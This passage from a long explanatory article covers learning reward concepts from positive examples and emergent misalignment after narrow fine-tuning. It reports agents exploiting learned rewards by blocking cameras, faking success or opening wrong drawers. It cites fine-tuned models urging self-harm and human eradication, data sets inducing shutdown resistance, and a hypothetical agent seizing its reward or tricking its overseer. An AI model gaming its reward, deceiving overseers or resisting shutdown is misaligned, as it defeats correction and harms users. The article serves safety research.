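The classifier flagged skydiving planes because their flight paths resembled those of its positive examples, and SKYNET's classifier may have flagged a journalist for a similar reason. But the reporters treated each flagged plane as a lead and checked it before publishing anything. They could use evidence that the classifier did not have, such as who owned the plane, to tell a skydiving company from a police department even when their flight paths looked alike. The concept was also clearer than SKYNET's, since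 whether a government agency operates a plane is a matter of fact that does not depend on how many planes the newsroom hopes to find. When a flagged plane was a false positive, the reporters lost some time and could drop the lead.

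## What happens when the learned concept becomes an agent's goal?

The reporters in the last section could check each flagged plane before acting on it. In other systems, the learned concept serves as the goal of a program that acts, called an agent. In **reinforcement learning**, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its way of choosing actions (its **policy**) to collect more reward. Engineers often cannot write a formula for "the book is on the shelf", so they train a classifier on photographs of books on shelves and use its score as the reward. The agent then searches for whatever scores highly, including anything the classifier accepts by mistake.

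### How search magnifies a rare error

Suppose an agent could bring about 10,000 different outcomes, of which 100 are real successes. A classifier accepts 90 of the successes and 10 of the 9,900 failures, so its precision and recall are both 90% and its false positive rate is about 0.1%. The 10 accepted failures all score higher than any success. The agent draws outcomes at random, brings about the one with the highest score, and does nothing if the classifier accepts none of them.

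| Outcomes the agent considers | Real success | Accepted failure | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 1.0% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 53.9% | 9.5% | 36.6% |
| 250 | 69.8% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With a short search, the agent succeeds in about nine out of ten cases where it acts. The success rate peaks at about 250 outcomes, and searching more after that makes the result worse. The classifier is the same in every row.

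The result depends on where the accepted failures fall on the scale. If their scores were distributed like those of the successes, the agent would pick a failure 10% of the time, however long it searched. Raising the threshold for acceptance would not help in the example above, because it would reject every success before it rejected any failure.

Errors at the top of the scale are a realistic worry. In a research agenda for AI alignment, Taylor et al. (2016) point out that a classifier's negative training examples need to represent the negatives it will be used on, and that training data often lacks the strange edge cases an optimizer finds. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that if an objective depends on only some variables, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values.

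### Learning a reward from examples of success

The simplest method trains a classifier on successful and unsuccessful states, and rewards the agent with the logarithm of the classifier's probability of success. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that this fails when the agent reaches states unlike any in the training data and the classifier wrongly labels some of them as successes. They argue that only a set of failures covering every state the agent could reach would prevent this.

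Another option is to take the failures from the agent's own attempts. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to tell an expert's demonstrations from the agent's attempts, and rewards the agent for attempts that look like the expert's. But when the agent starts to succeed, its successes still count as negative examples. The classifier can then tell them from the demonstrations only by irrelevant details, such as the lighting.

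*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) instead treats the agent's attempts as unlabeled, which makes this a PU learning problem. Xu and Denil train the classifier D with the non-negative risk estimator described earlier, using the demonstrations as positives. The class prior π is now the assumed share of successes in the agent's experience. The reward for reaching state s is −log(1 − D(s)), which rises with the predicted probability of success.

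The same estimator can also limit a reward model trained on states with known rewards. Those states are the positives, and the agent receives the predicted reward only where D is above 0.5, since the prediction should be reliable there.

Xu and Denil tested both uses on three simulated tasks: walking, lifting a banana-shaped object and stacking cubes. They used 50 recorded runs for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. With demonstrations, the PU method nearly matched the expert at lifting. It beat GAIL by a wide margin at stacking but fell short of the best possible performance.

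In the experiments with reward models, some agents clearly exploited the reward. One held a walking pose without moving. Another dropped the object while its gripper was outside the camera's view, and a third hid all the cubes by blocking the camera. The ordinary reward model gave high rewards to all three agents, but the PU version did not.

The developer has to choose π, the assumed share of successes among the agent's attempts. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Lower values biased the classifier toward rejecting everything, and higher values toward accepting everything. The true share also changes as the agent improves, so 0.5 is a large overestimate early in training, when almost every attempt fails. Xu and Denil leave how to adjust π during training to future work.

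Unlabeled successes also matter when an agent learns from recorded attempts and cannot try things out. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, used 8,000 recorded attempts at each of four tasks with a simulated arm. They marked 161 to 298 attempts per task as demonstrations, though about a quarter of all attempts had succeeded. On a sliding task, the average score was 58 when every unlabeled state received a reward of zero, 173 with a learned reward model that treated unlabeled states as failures, and 214 with a positive-unlabeled (PU) version of that model. Training on the true reward gave 312.

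Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, do without a separate reward model. Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether action a in state s will lead to success later on. It maximizes

(1 − γ) · E₁[log C(s, a)] + E₂[γw · log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a))],

where E₁ is an average over the user's examples of success and E₂ an average over the agent's recorded steps. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to success in the distant future, and w is the value of C/(1 − C) at the next step. The first term pushes C toward 1 on the examples, and the last pushes it toward 0 on ordinary steps. The middle term raises the score of a step if the next step scores well, so credit spreads backward from the successes to the actions that lead to them.

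With 200 examples of success per task, this method outperformed earlier ones, including Xu and Denil's, on all seven simulated manipulation tasks. It learned to hammer a nail and to pick objects from a bin, where the others made no progress. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and it struggled with harder tasks when it had only camera images.

Success examples also leave a basic question open. By Bayes' rule,

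P(success | s) = P(s | success) · P(success) / P(s),

and the examples reveal only P(s | success). Eysenbach and colleagues imagine a person who provides examples of tidying up and mostly uses a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. If the method assumes that the person and the robot visit the same places equally often, it will rate high shelves as more successful than low ones. Their standard method makes this assumption. A more cautious version assumes the least favorable P(s), and the best policy is then to reach as many of the different successes as possible, including the difficult ones.

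### Asking the user about the highest scores

At fixed intervals, Singh and colleagues' robot shows the user one camera image and asks whether the task is complete. It picks the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than the common alternative of asking about the images on which the classifier is least certain. The questions are meant to remove the false positives that attract the agent, and those have high scores. In the worked example, ten questions about the highest-scoring outcomes would expose all ten accepted failures, while a question about a random outcome would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one.

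A test of the idea on a real robot arm used 80 example images per task. The table compares a plain classifier with one that uses the agent's own states as negatives, one that uses questions, and one that uses both.

| Task | Questions | Plain classifier | Own states as negatives | Questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
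| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, so a true success rate of about 70% could still produce a score of 100%, but the difference from the plain classifier is large. Training took 6,200 to 25,000 steps, of which the user labeled at most about 0.4%. Questions alone were not enough for the bookshelf task.

The method also relies on the user to recognize failures, and people miss some. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 runs that an existing benchmark counted as successes and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent was supposed to find an item pictured by a desktop screenshot but found a phone screenshot instead.

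### Do current reward models have the same weakness?

Developers now often use a vision-language model as the judge, because it can assess any task they can describe in words. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that such models reward failures more often than they overlook successes, and argued that rewarding failures may do more harm to learning. In an experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut collected increasing predicted reward but never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel.

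*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could tell success from failure in 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, for which guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, scored 0.773, and cropping the images to the relevant area raised its score to 0.797. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts are in contact. The study also examined one model's reasoning and found that it leaned toward "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and that more reasoning did not help.

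A reward model's overall accuracy does not show which failures an agent will learn. *Robometer* (2026) introduced a reward model of that name and compared it with the earlier RoboReward model while a robot was learning. RoboReward marked 51 attempts as successful, but 45 of them were failures, often because the robot had handled the wrong object. Robometer marked 18 attempts as successful, and all of them were. But *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Robometer makes the same kind of mistake on other tasks.

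When a simulated robot was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet with Robometer's score as the reward, its success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but it also opened the wrong drawer in 25% of attempts, up from 14%. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 14 points and left the wrong-drawer rate almost unchanged. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8% before training, 24% after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the true success signal.

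Two common checks would not have revealed this problem. The success rate rose during training, and the reward model, Robometer, ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. That percentage was high because most failed attempts achieved little, but Robometer ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

A formula explains why both outcomes became more common. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the initial policy. The ideal policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for other failures. If every attempt had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and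 wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for the other outcomes. As β approaches zero, the policy produces only the highest-scoring attempts, as in the last row of the worked example.

Developers can apply this rule before training by scoring attempts from the initial policy. Luo and colleagues predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies, and made seven of those predictions in advance. In a stacking task, the rule flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two. The check needs only 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. But someone has to label the wrong-object failures, so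 the check covers only mistakes that the developer has already thought of.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting place, re-rendered the images and scored the new ones. In the flagged stacking arrangement, this eliminated wrong-cube stacks, and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%. Cancelling the reward whenever an unnamed object moved did not work for the drawers, because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers.

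A stricter threshold is a simpler remedy. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. This works only when false positives score lower than successes, and Robometer's averages of 0.61 and 0.64 are so close that a threshold could hardly separate the two groups. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes a cautious reward model that gives unclear cases low scores. This reduces exploitation, but it can also withhold reward from near misses that the agent needs to learn from.

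### Conservative concepts and conservative plans

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed learning a different boundary, rather than using a threshold to tighten one the system has already learned. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes the aim as a simple concept that accepts as few things as possible. In the earlier example of 3, 5, 13 and 19, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits this description better than "odd numbers", which is too wide, or "only these four", which is not simple.

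One early idea for giving AI good values was to train it on smiling faces as examples of the outcomes it should produce. The simplest concept that fits those examples might also include microscopic smiley faces, and a powerful agent could make far more of those than real smiles. A conservative concept might include only the smiles of humans who are feeling pleasure.

Another example is an agent that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If the training data contains no poisoned burritos, the simplest rule that fits the data need not exclude poison. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example might not rule out ricin, and adding examples of both might not rule out radioactive iodine. A narrow boundary could exclude all three because none of the good burritos contained them. In a version from Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that uses only positive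 examples, the agent sees 20 burritos and makes a 21st very similar to them. The developer has to supply good examples but doesn't have to list every danger.

A reader asked whether this was just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. Yudkowsky replied that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the developer does not know about. A heavier penalty for accepting poisoned burritos has no effect if the training data contain none.

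**Conservative planning** applies the same idea to the agent's methods. An agent making a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, because people normally do it that way, rather than build it with nanomachines. If an unusual step had important advantages, the agent could ask the user before taking it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes a design in which one parameter controls how reluctant the agent is to cause anything unprecedented. At higher settings, the agent has to observe for longer before acting and is less likely to outperform a human.

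Nobody has yet defined precisely how narrow a conservative concept should be. Taylor et al. give the example of an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. It should not make a tiny screwdriver just because that is cheaper, but it should also not refuse to make any screwdriver that differs from the 10,000 it has seen. They suggest accepting only unambiguous cases, perhaps using "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. A KWIK learner keeps every plausible hypothesis, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. The items that all the hypotheses accept form the closure described earlier, so this approach also requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. Efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple hypothesis classes.

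### Objections and replies

Even a narrow boundary may contain something dangerous, and a strong search could find it. In the worked example, if the boundary accepted one failure instead of ten, the agent would reach the same risk by searching ten times as long. Arbital suggests two safeguards against this. One is to have a user check unusual steps, which is only as reliable as the user. The other is to treat an outcome as unusual if it is the only one inside the boundary with some special property that the agent was searching for. This is hard to define, because any outcome the agent plans is special in that the agent planned it.

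Another response is to limit the search. Taylor et al. describe "quantilizers", which choose at random from, say, the top 1% of possible actions. In the worked example, the top 1% are the 100 outcomes that the classifier accepts, so the agent would succeed 90% of the time. It is hard to find a set of actions in which a random choice is safe and a random choice from the top 1% still completes the task.

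A conservative concept also has to describe what is in the world rather than how it looks, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Taylor et al. imagine an agent that has to put a sandwich in a room. It could place a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and trick a person into pressing the button that signals success. They suggest that the agent compare states by the future observations it predicts from each, since moving the camera would reveal the photograph. But the agent could feed its sensors from a simulated world and make every later observation fit too. To rule that out, they suggest taking into account how the state came about.

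The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) questioned whether conservative concepts need a method of their own. He suggested making the thing most likely to be a burrito, given many hypotheses about what a burrito is, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky replied that this could still lead to extremes. If the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the agent might remove every trace of staleness and end up with something unlike any normal burrito. It might also make a strange object whose appearance leaves people completely certain it is a burrito.

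Christiano also doubts that a system will extend a concept to new cases as its developer intends, a prospect he called "hopeless" in another comment that week (Christiano, 2016). There he proposed defining a burrito as whatever an actual evaluation process would accept, given enough time. An agent that could learn which things are definitely burritos would then earn the most reward by making those, so the developer would not have to specify a narrow concept.

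Yudkowsky answered that drawing a narrow boundary around sample burritos seems much easier than building an evaluator that can detect every poison, and that the agent might seize control of the reward. Christiano thought the key question was how capable the evaluator has to be. If it needs to be only modestly more capable than the agent, the developer could evaluate 1% of the burritos and use 50 times as much computing power on each evaluation as the agent uses to make a burrito. He expected some strategy to let such an evaluator succeed, but called finding it the biggest open problem for this approach.

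Some recent systems use more computation for the evaluator. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier for computer-using agents that makes tens of tool calls to gather evidence about each run, and about ten times as many calls in total as a judge that answers in one step. If a recording contains no evidence about a requirement, the verifier abstains instead of guessing from appearances, so those runs have no verdict to use as a reward.

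## Why does fine-tuning a language model on narrow examples change it elsewhere?

Developers adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of prompts paired with the answers they want. A set about customer refunds contains refund questions and good replies. It seldom includes questions about poetry or medicine with answers showing that the model should handle them as before. Fine-tuning data therefore work much like positive examples, because they show the wanted behavior without showing where it should stop. This comparison is an interpretation, since the researchers behind the experiments below do not use the terms of PU learning.

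Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behavior on cases that closely resemble the training examples. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a model trained to answer the question "Is this a cyber attack?" that also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on examples of rejecting false claims also rejected some true ones. Adding examples of accepting true claims reduced the error, just as labeled non-members would help a learner narrow a concept.

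A large narrow sample might seem to limit the spread by itself. Under the size principle, thousands of examples that all concern code would be strong evidence for a boundary around code. But standard fine-tuning makes no use of this evidence. For prompts xᵢ and answers yᵢ, it minimizes

−Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ),

which scores the answers and ignores how anyone chose the prompts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, train their models this way, for example. A model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged has the same loss as one that writes the same code and also gives dangerous medical advice. This is the weak sampling described earlier, so more examples do not favor the narrower behavior, and the model's inductive bias has to decide between the two.

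### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming requests answered with insecure code and no mention of the security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues and colleagues recount that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers use the term **emergent misalignment** for broad harmful behavior in a language model after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

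Betley and colleagues also trained models on control sets. One contained secure code. Another contained insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *An Emergent Mirage* that the matched controls avoided the effect. The classroom control is more informative because it shows that insecure code is not enough to cause the effect. The original examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", but the classroom examples fit only the first.

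The size of the effect varies widely. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment* reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of responses, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, gave them only 4% to 5% of the time. Many later studies reuse eight of the original questions and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so the measured rate depends on the questions, the judge and both thresholds.

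Domingues and colleagues built a broader test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, and applied it to eight models and 13 fine-tuning sets. They removed test items from the same domain as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code was not scored on writing malware. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so neither the subject of the prompts nor fine-tuning itself can explain the effect.

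They also found that models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in very different ways. They cite an earlier study which found that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things directly. The training examples therefore influence which kinds of misbehavior spread, as well as how far they spread.

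### Bird names and economics answers

Harmless examples can also change a model's behavior elsewhere. In December 2025, Betley and other colleagues reported training a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by naming the telegraph as a major recent invention. They called such effects **weird generalization**. The old names fit both a narrow rule about birds and the wider rule "answer as someone would have in the 19th century", and none of the examples ruled out the wider one.

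Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested a more ordinary case. They collected 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint. The answers were dry, academic and defensible, and named no party or politician. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers separately. A judge model scored the resulting models' answers to new questions from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing).

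On subjects outside economics, the right-leaning set moved the average answer 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning set moved it 0.17 to the left. The shift reached criminal justice, the environment and vacation planning. Answers to nonpolitical questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The balanced set also moved the model somewhat to the right, so part of the right-leaning model's shift may come from economics as a subject. In Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, the shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

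Graham and colleagues also asked 85 questions that invite hard-right views and 85 that invite hard-left ones. The table gives the average extremity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

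The model trained on right-leaning answers became more extreme by about the same amount on the left-wing questions as on the right-wing ones. A learned ideology cannot fully explain this. Fine-tuning may also have made the model more willing to go along with a leading question.

The style of the examples can spread as well as their content. In another experiment, the training examples were 100 accurate answers about food safety, written in the tone of a wellness magazine that calls food "clean" or "contaminated". The resulting model pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 instead of 0.74. It also became more credulous on health questions, by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its answers to the control questions, which should not have changed, shifted by 0.27, so some of the shift was not specific to beliefs about science.

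Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the prompt of the original GPT-4.1 to separate what the examples convey from what training adds. This reproduced most of the shift from fine-tuning on economics questions, but usually much less of the shift on other subjects. Examples in a prompt can therefore show the direction in which the change spreads, but they understate its size.

The direction of the change is not always so easy to interpret. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two models, one trained to favor teams from coastal regions of the United States and the other to favor southern teams. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The models' political answers changed, but the researchers found no clear reason for the particular changes.

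### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A narrow solution does exist. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) managed to train models that gave bad advice on one subject and behaved normally elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce such models. They had to add a penalty based on the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

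KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

Here P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and the original model give to answer y, and the sum runs over all answers. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. If fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 20% and scaled down all the others by the same factor, the divergence would be about 0.43. Applying the penalty to prompts outside the chosen subject keeps the model's behavior on them steady.

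These extra prompts do the job of labeled non-members. Each comes with a correct response, the original model's, and the broad solution gets it wrong. (A later section considers such penalties as a remedy.)

Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions to see why training tends to produce the broad one. The broad solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, since its loss rose less when they disturbed the weights. A likely reason is that a narrow solution needs both the bad advice and a way of recognizing when to give it, while the broad solution needs only the bad advice.

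On this account, a model tends to generalize beyond its examples, contrary to the usual view that learners stay close to them. A narrow sample gives the narrow solution no advantage, and that solution may also be harder to represent. If it is, more examples of the same kind probably would not help the model learn it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using different schedules for how fast the weights change. No schedule produced a model that behaved noticeably better on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' result but doesn't extend it far, because the search covered only one model and one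 data set.

### A learned persona

Ease of learning does not explain why the broad behavior takes the form it does. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, so it can already write as a Victorian naturalist or a malicious programmer. According to the persona explanation, fine-tuning only needs to make one of these characters more likely to appear. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) generalizes this idea and demonstrates it in deliberately artificial models. If a model is a mixture of several policies, training may change which one it expresses without changing the policies themselves.

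The explanation accounts well for the bird names. A few names contain no information about the telegraph, so the model must have already associated them with it. It also accounts for the classroom control, because a helpful teacher and a saboteur may write the same insecure code. Evidence from the model's internals also supports the explanation. Rao and colleagues describe a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, who found an internal feature corresponding to a toxic persona. Its activity was the best predictor of emergent misalignment, and changing such features changed the model's behavior.

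A model can switch persona without fine-tuning. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler into the prompt of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The prompt changed no weights, so the model must already have had the persona. Graham and colleagues, however, found that examples of insecure code in a prompt did not reproduce the broad misalignment that training on them causes. They suggest that a prompt cannot override safety training.

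A persona does not explain some results well. The economics models also changed their answers about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original GPT-4.1 chose the right-hand, clockwise or similar option 47% of the time, compared with 54% to 55% for models trained on right-leaning answers and 39% to 42% for models trained on left-leaning answers. A conservative economist would have no reason to prefer stirring clockwise, so the words "left" and "right" probably caused this effect, which Graham and colleagues think may be a shallow association. They attribute their overall results only partly to a persona.

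The associations that a persona depends on may also be less stable than the explanation suggests. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of the open model OLMo3-32B saved at different points in its original training. Given about 90 to 100 generic facts about Hitler, later versions named him about 90% of the time. But their accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some saved versions more misaligned and others slightly safer. Wen and colleagues suspect that the connections between insecure code and other bad behavior form and break during training. If so, whether a data set has side effects depends on which saved version a developer fine-tunes.

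### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the persona explanation makes the effect look more mysterious than it is. They predicted which prompts would produce harmful answers by using only the original model:

1. Run the original model on the fine-tuning prompts, record its internal activations in a middle layer, and average them.
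2. Do the same for each test prompt, and measure how far its activations lie from that average (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them).
3. Fine-tune the model, then have GPT-5.4 score its answers to the test prompts for harm.

The main test used 822 real user requests that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, harm fell as distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. This resembles Shepard's generalization gradient, except that distance is measured in the model's own representations instead of a person's psychological space.

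The figure of −0.73 is favorable because Li and colleagues averaged harm scores across prompts at similar distances, which hides differences between individual prompts, and reported the layer that worked best for each model. Other layers showed the same pattern, though often more weakly. In the medical, financial and sports advice sets, but not in insecure code, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something harmful.

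Distance also barely predicted the effects of small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues added random tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of a question, its harm scores could differ by more than 50 points. A direction fitted to the harm scores of other prompts predicted these differences better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but finding that direction required the fine-tuned model's answers.

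Rewriting the training data to present the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Most test questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code, so the rewriting made the training data less similar to them. This is better evidence than a correlation that similarity between the training data and the test questions affects misalignment, because the researchers changed the data and observed the result.

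They then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of prompting a model to behave badly. The table gives averages for four models on 2,000 user requests, without the filter for plausible harm.

| How the model came to misbehave | Correlation of harm with distance | Average harm score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| An instruction to be evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
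| Eight harmful examples in the prompt | +0.43 | 17.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a general evil persona does not explain emergent misalignment, but their averages hide large differences between models. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the correlation was nearly the same with the instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). A persona could also be responsible even if harm falls with distance from the training data, because fine-tuning may make a malicious character more likely mainly on prompts like that data.

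### Is there one direction for misalignment?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed that models that become misaligned after fine-tuning on different data sets share an internal direction. This direction is the difference between a model's average activations when it gives misaligned answers and when it gives aligned ones. Removing it from the activations reduces the misbehavior.

Li and colleagues found similar directions in models trained on advice. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

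These results contradict the claim that one direction underlies all emergent misalignment. They do not contradict the original measurements, which the advice sets largely reproduce. A developer who monitors activations would need to know which kind of data the direction came from. (The next section discusses such monitoring.)

The dispute over the common direction also does not undermine the comparison of broad and narrow solutions. Soligo and colleagues showed that training favors a solution that extends beyond one subject, which is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that such a solution does not extend equally everywhere.

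### How brittle is the effect?

Rao and colleagues tested whether misalignment lasts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The model seemed aligned again after about 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

The cure depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They also found no sudden change in the weights that reliably coincided with the change in behavior, although an earlier study had reported one. They conclude that the effect is brittle and that current evidence may overstate its robustness.

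The title *An Emergent Mirage* suggests a stronger conclusion than the experiments support. The first round of risky advice did misalign the model, so the study reproduces the basic effect. It mainly corrects earlier accounts of how quickly and permanently safe data can reverse the misalignment. The experiments used one model and mostly one subject, while Domingues and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a much wider comparison. The sensitivity to length agrees with Li and colleagues' result on format. Length and format affect the outcome even when developers intend to teach only the content of their examples.

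Findings on harmless data conflict more directly. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that several ordinary data sets made Qwen3-4B look misaligned under the usual test. Based on a reading of the answers, the post concludes that the test counts some responses that are not really emergent, but it still reports some effect. Zhang and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted set caused more. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the harmless controls showed almost no misalignment.

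One possible reason is that their controls used aligned answers to the same prompts, while answers written by strangers on a website may lack the caution that a chat model has learned. Training on such answers could make the model lose some of its earlier safety training, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This would be a different mechanism from learning a harmful goal or persona, but a single misalignment rate doesn't distinguish the two. Forgetting cannot easily explain why a model adopts a 19th-century worldview, or why training on the same economics questions can shift its politics in opposite directions.

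It is also uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) warns that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models trained on such mixtures. But side effects have occurred in commercial products. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that a data set of business skills made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a change the company discovered only after releasing the model.

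### Predicting side effects as a test of the theories

Each explanation should help predict which data sets will have side effects, but researchers had only a few dozen known cases for comparing the explanations. Ye and colleagues therefore built a system to search for more. It generates ordinary-looking data sets of about 150 examples, fine-tunes a small model on each, and keeps those that cause a chosen behavior, such as resisting shutdown. The search produced 6,575 data sets covering eight behaviors, and many had the same effect on larger models and other model families. This count doesn't show how common side effects are, because the system was searching for them.

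In 63% of trials, machine learning researchers who read a sample of 64 data sets could pick out a behavior that the data caused, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%. The signs of a side effect are therefore often present in the examples, even when a human reader misses them. Nobody has yet used the collection to compare the persona and distance explanations directly. The bird names would make a good first case, since Li and colleagues measured the distance correlation only for harmful data. For the distance explanation to hold, questions about recent inventions would have to lie close to old bird names in the original model's representations.

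## How can the spread be detected without labeled negatives?

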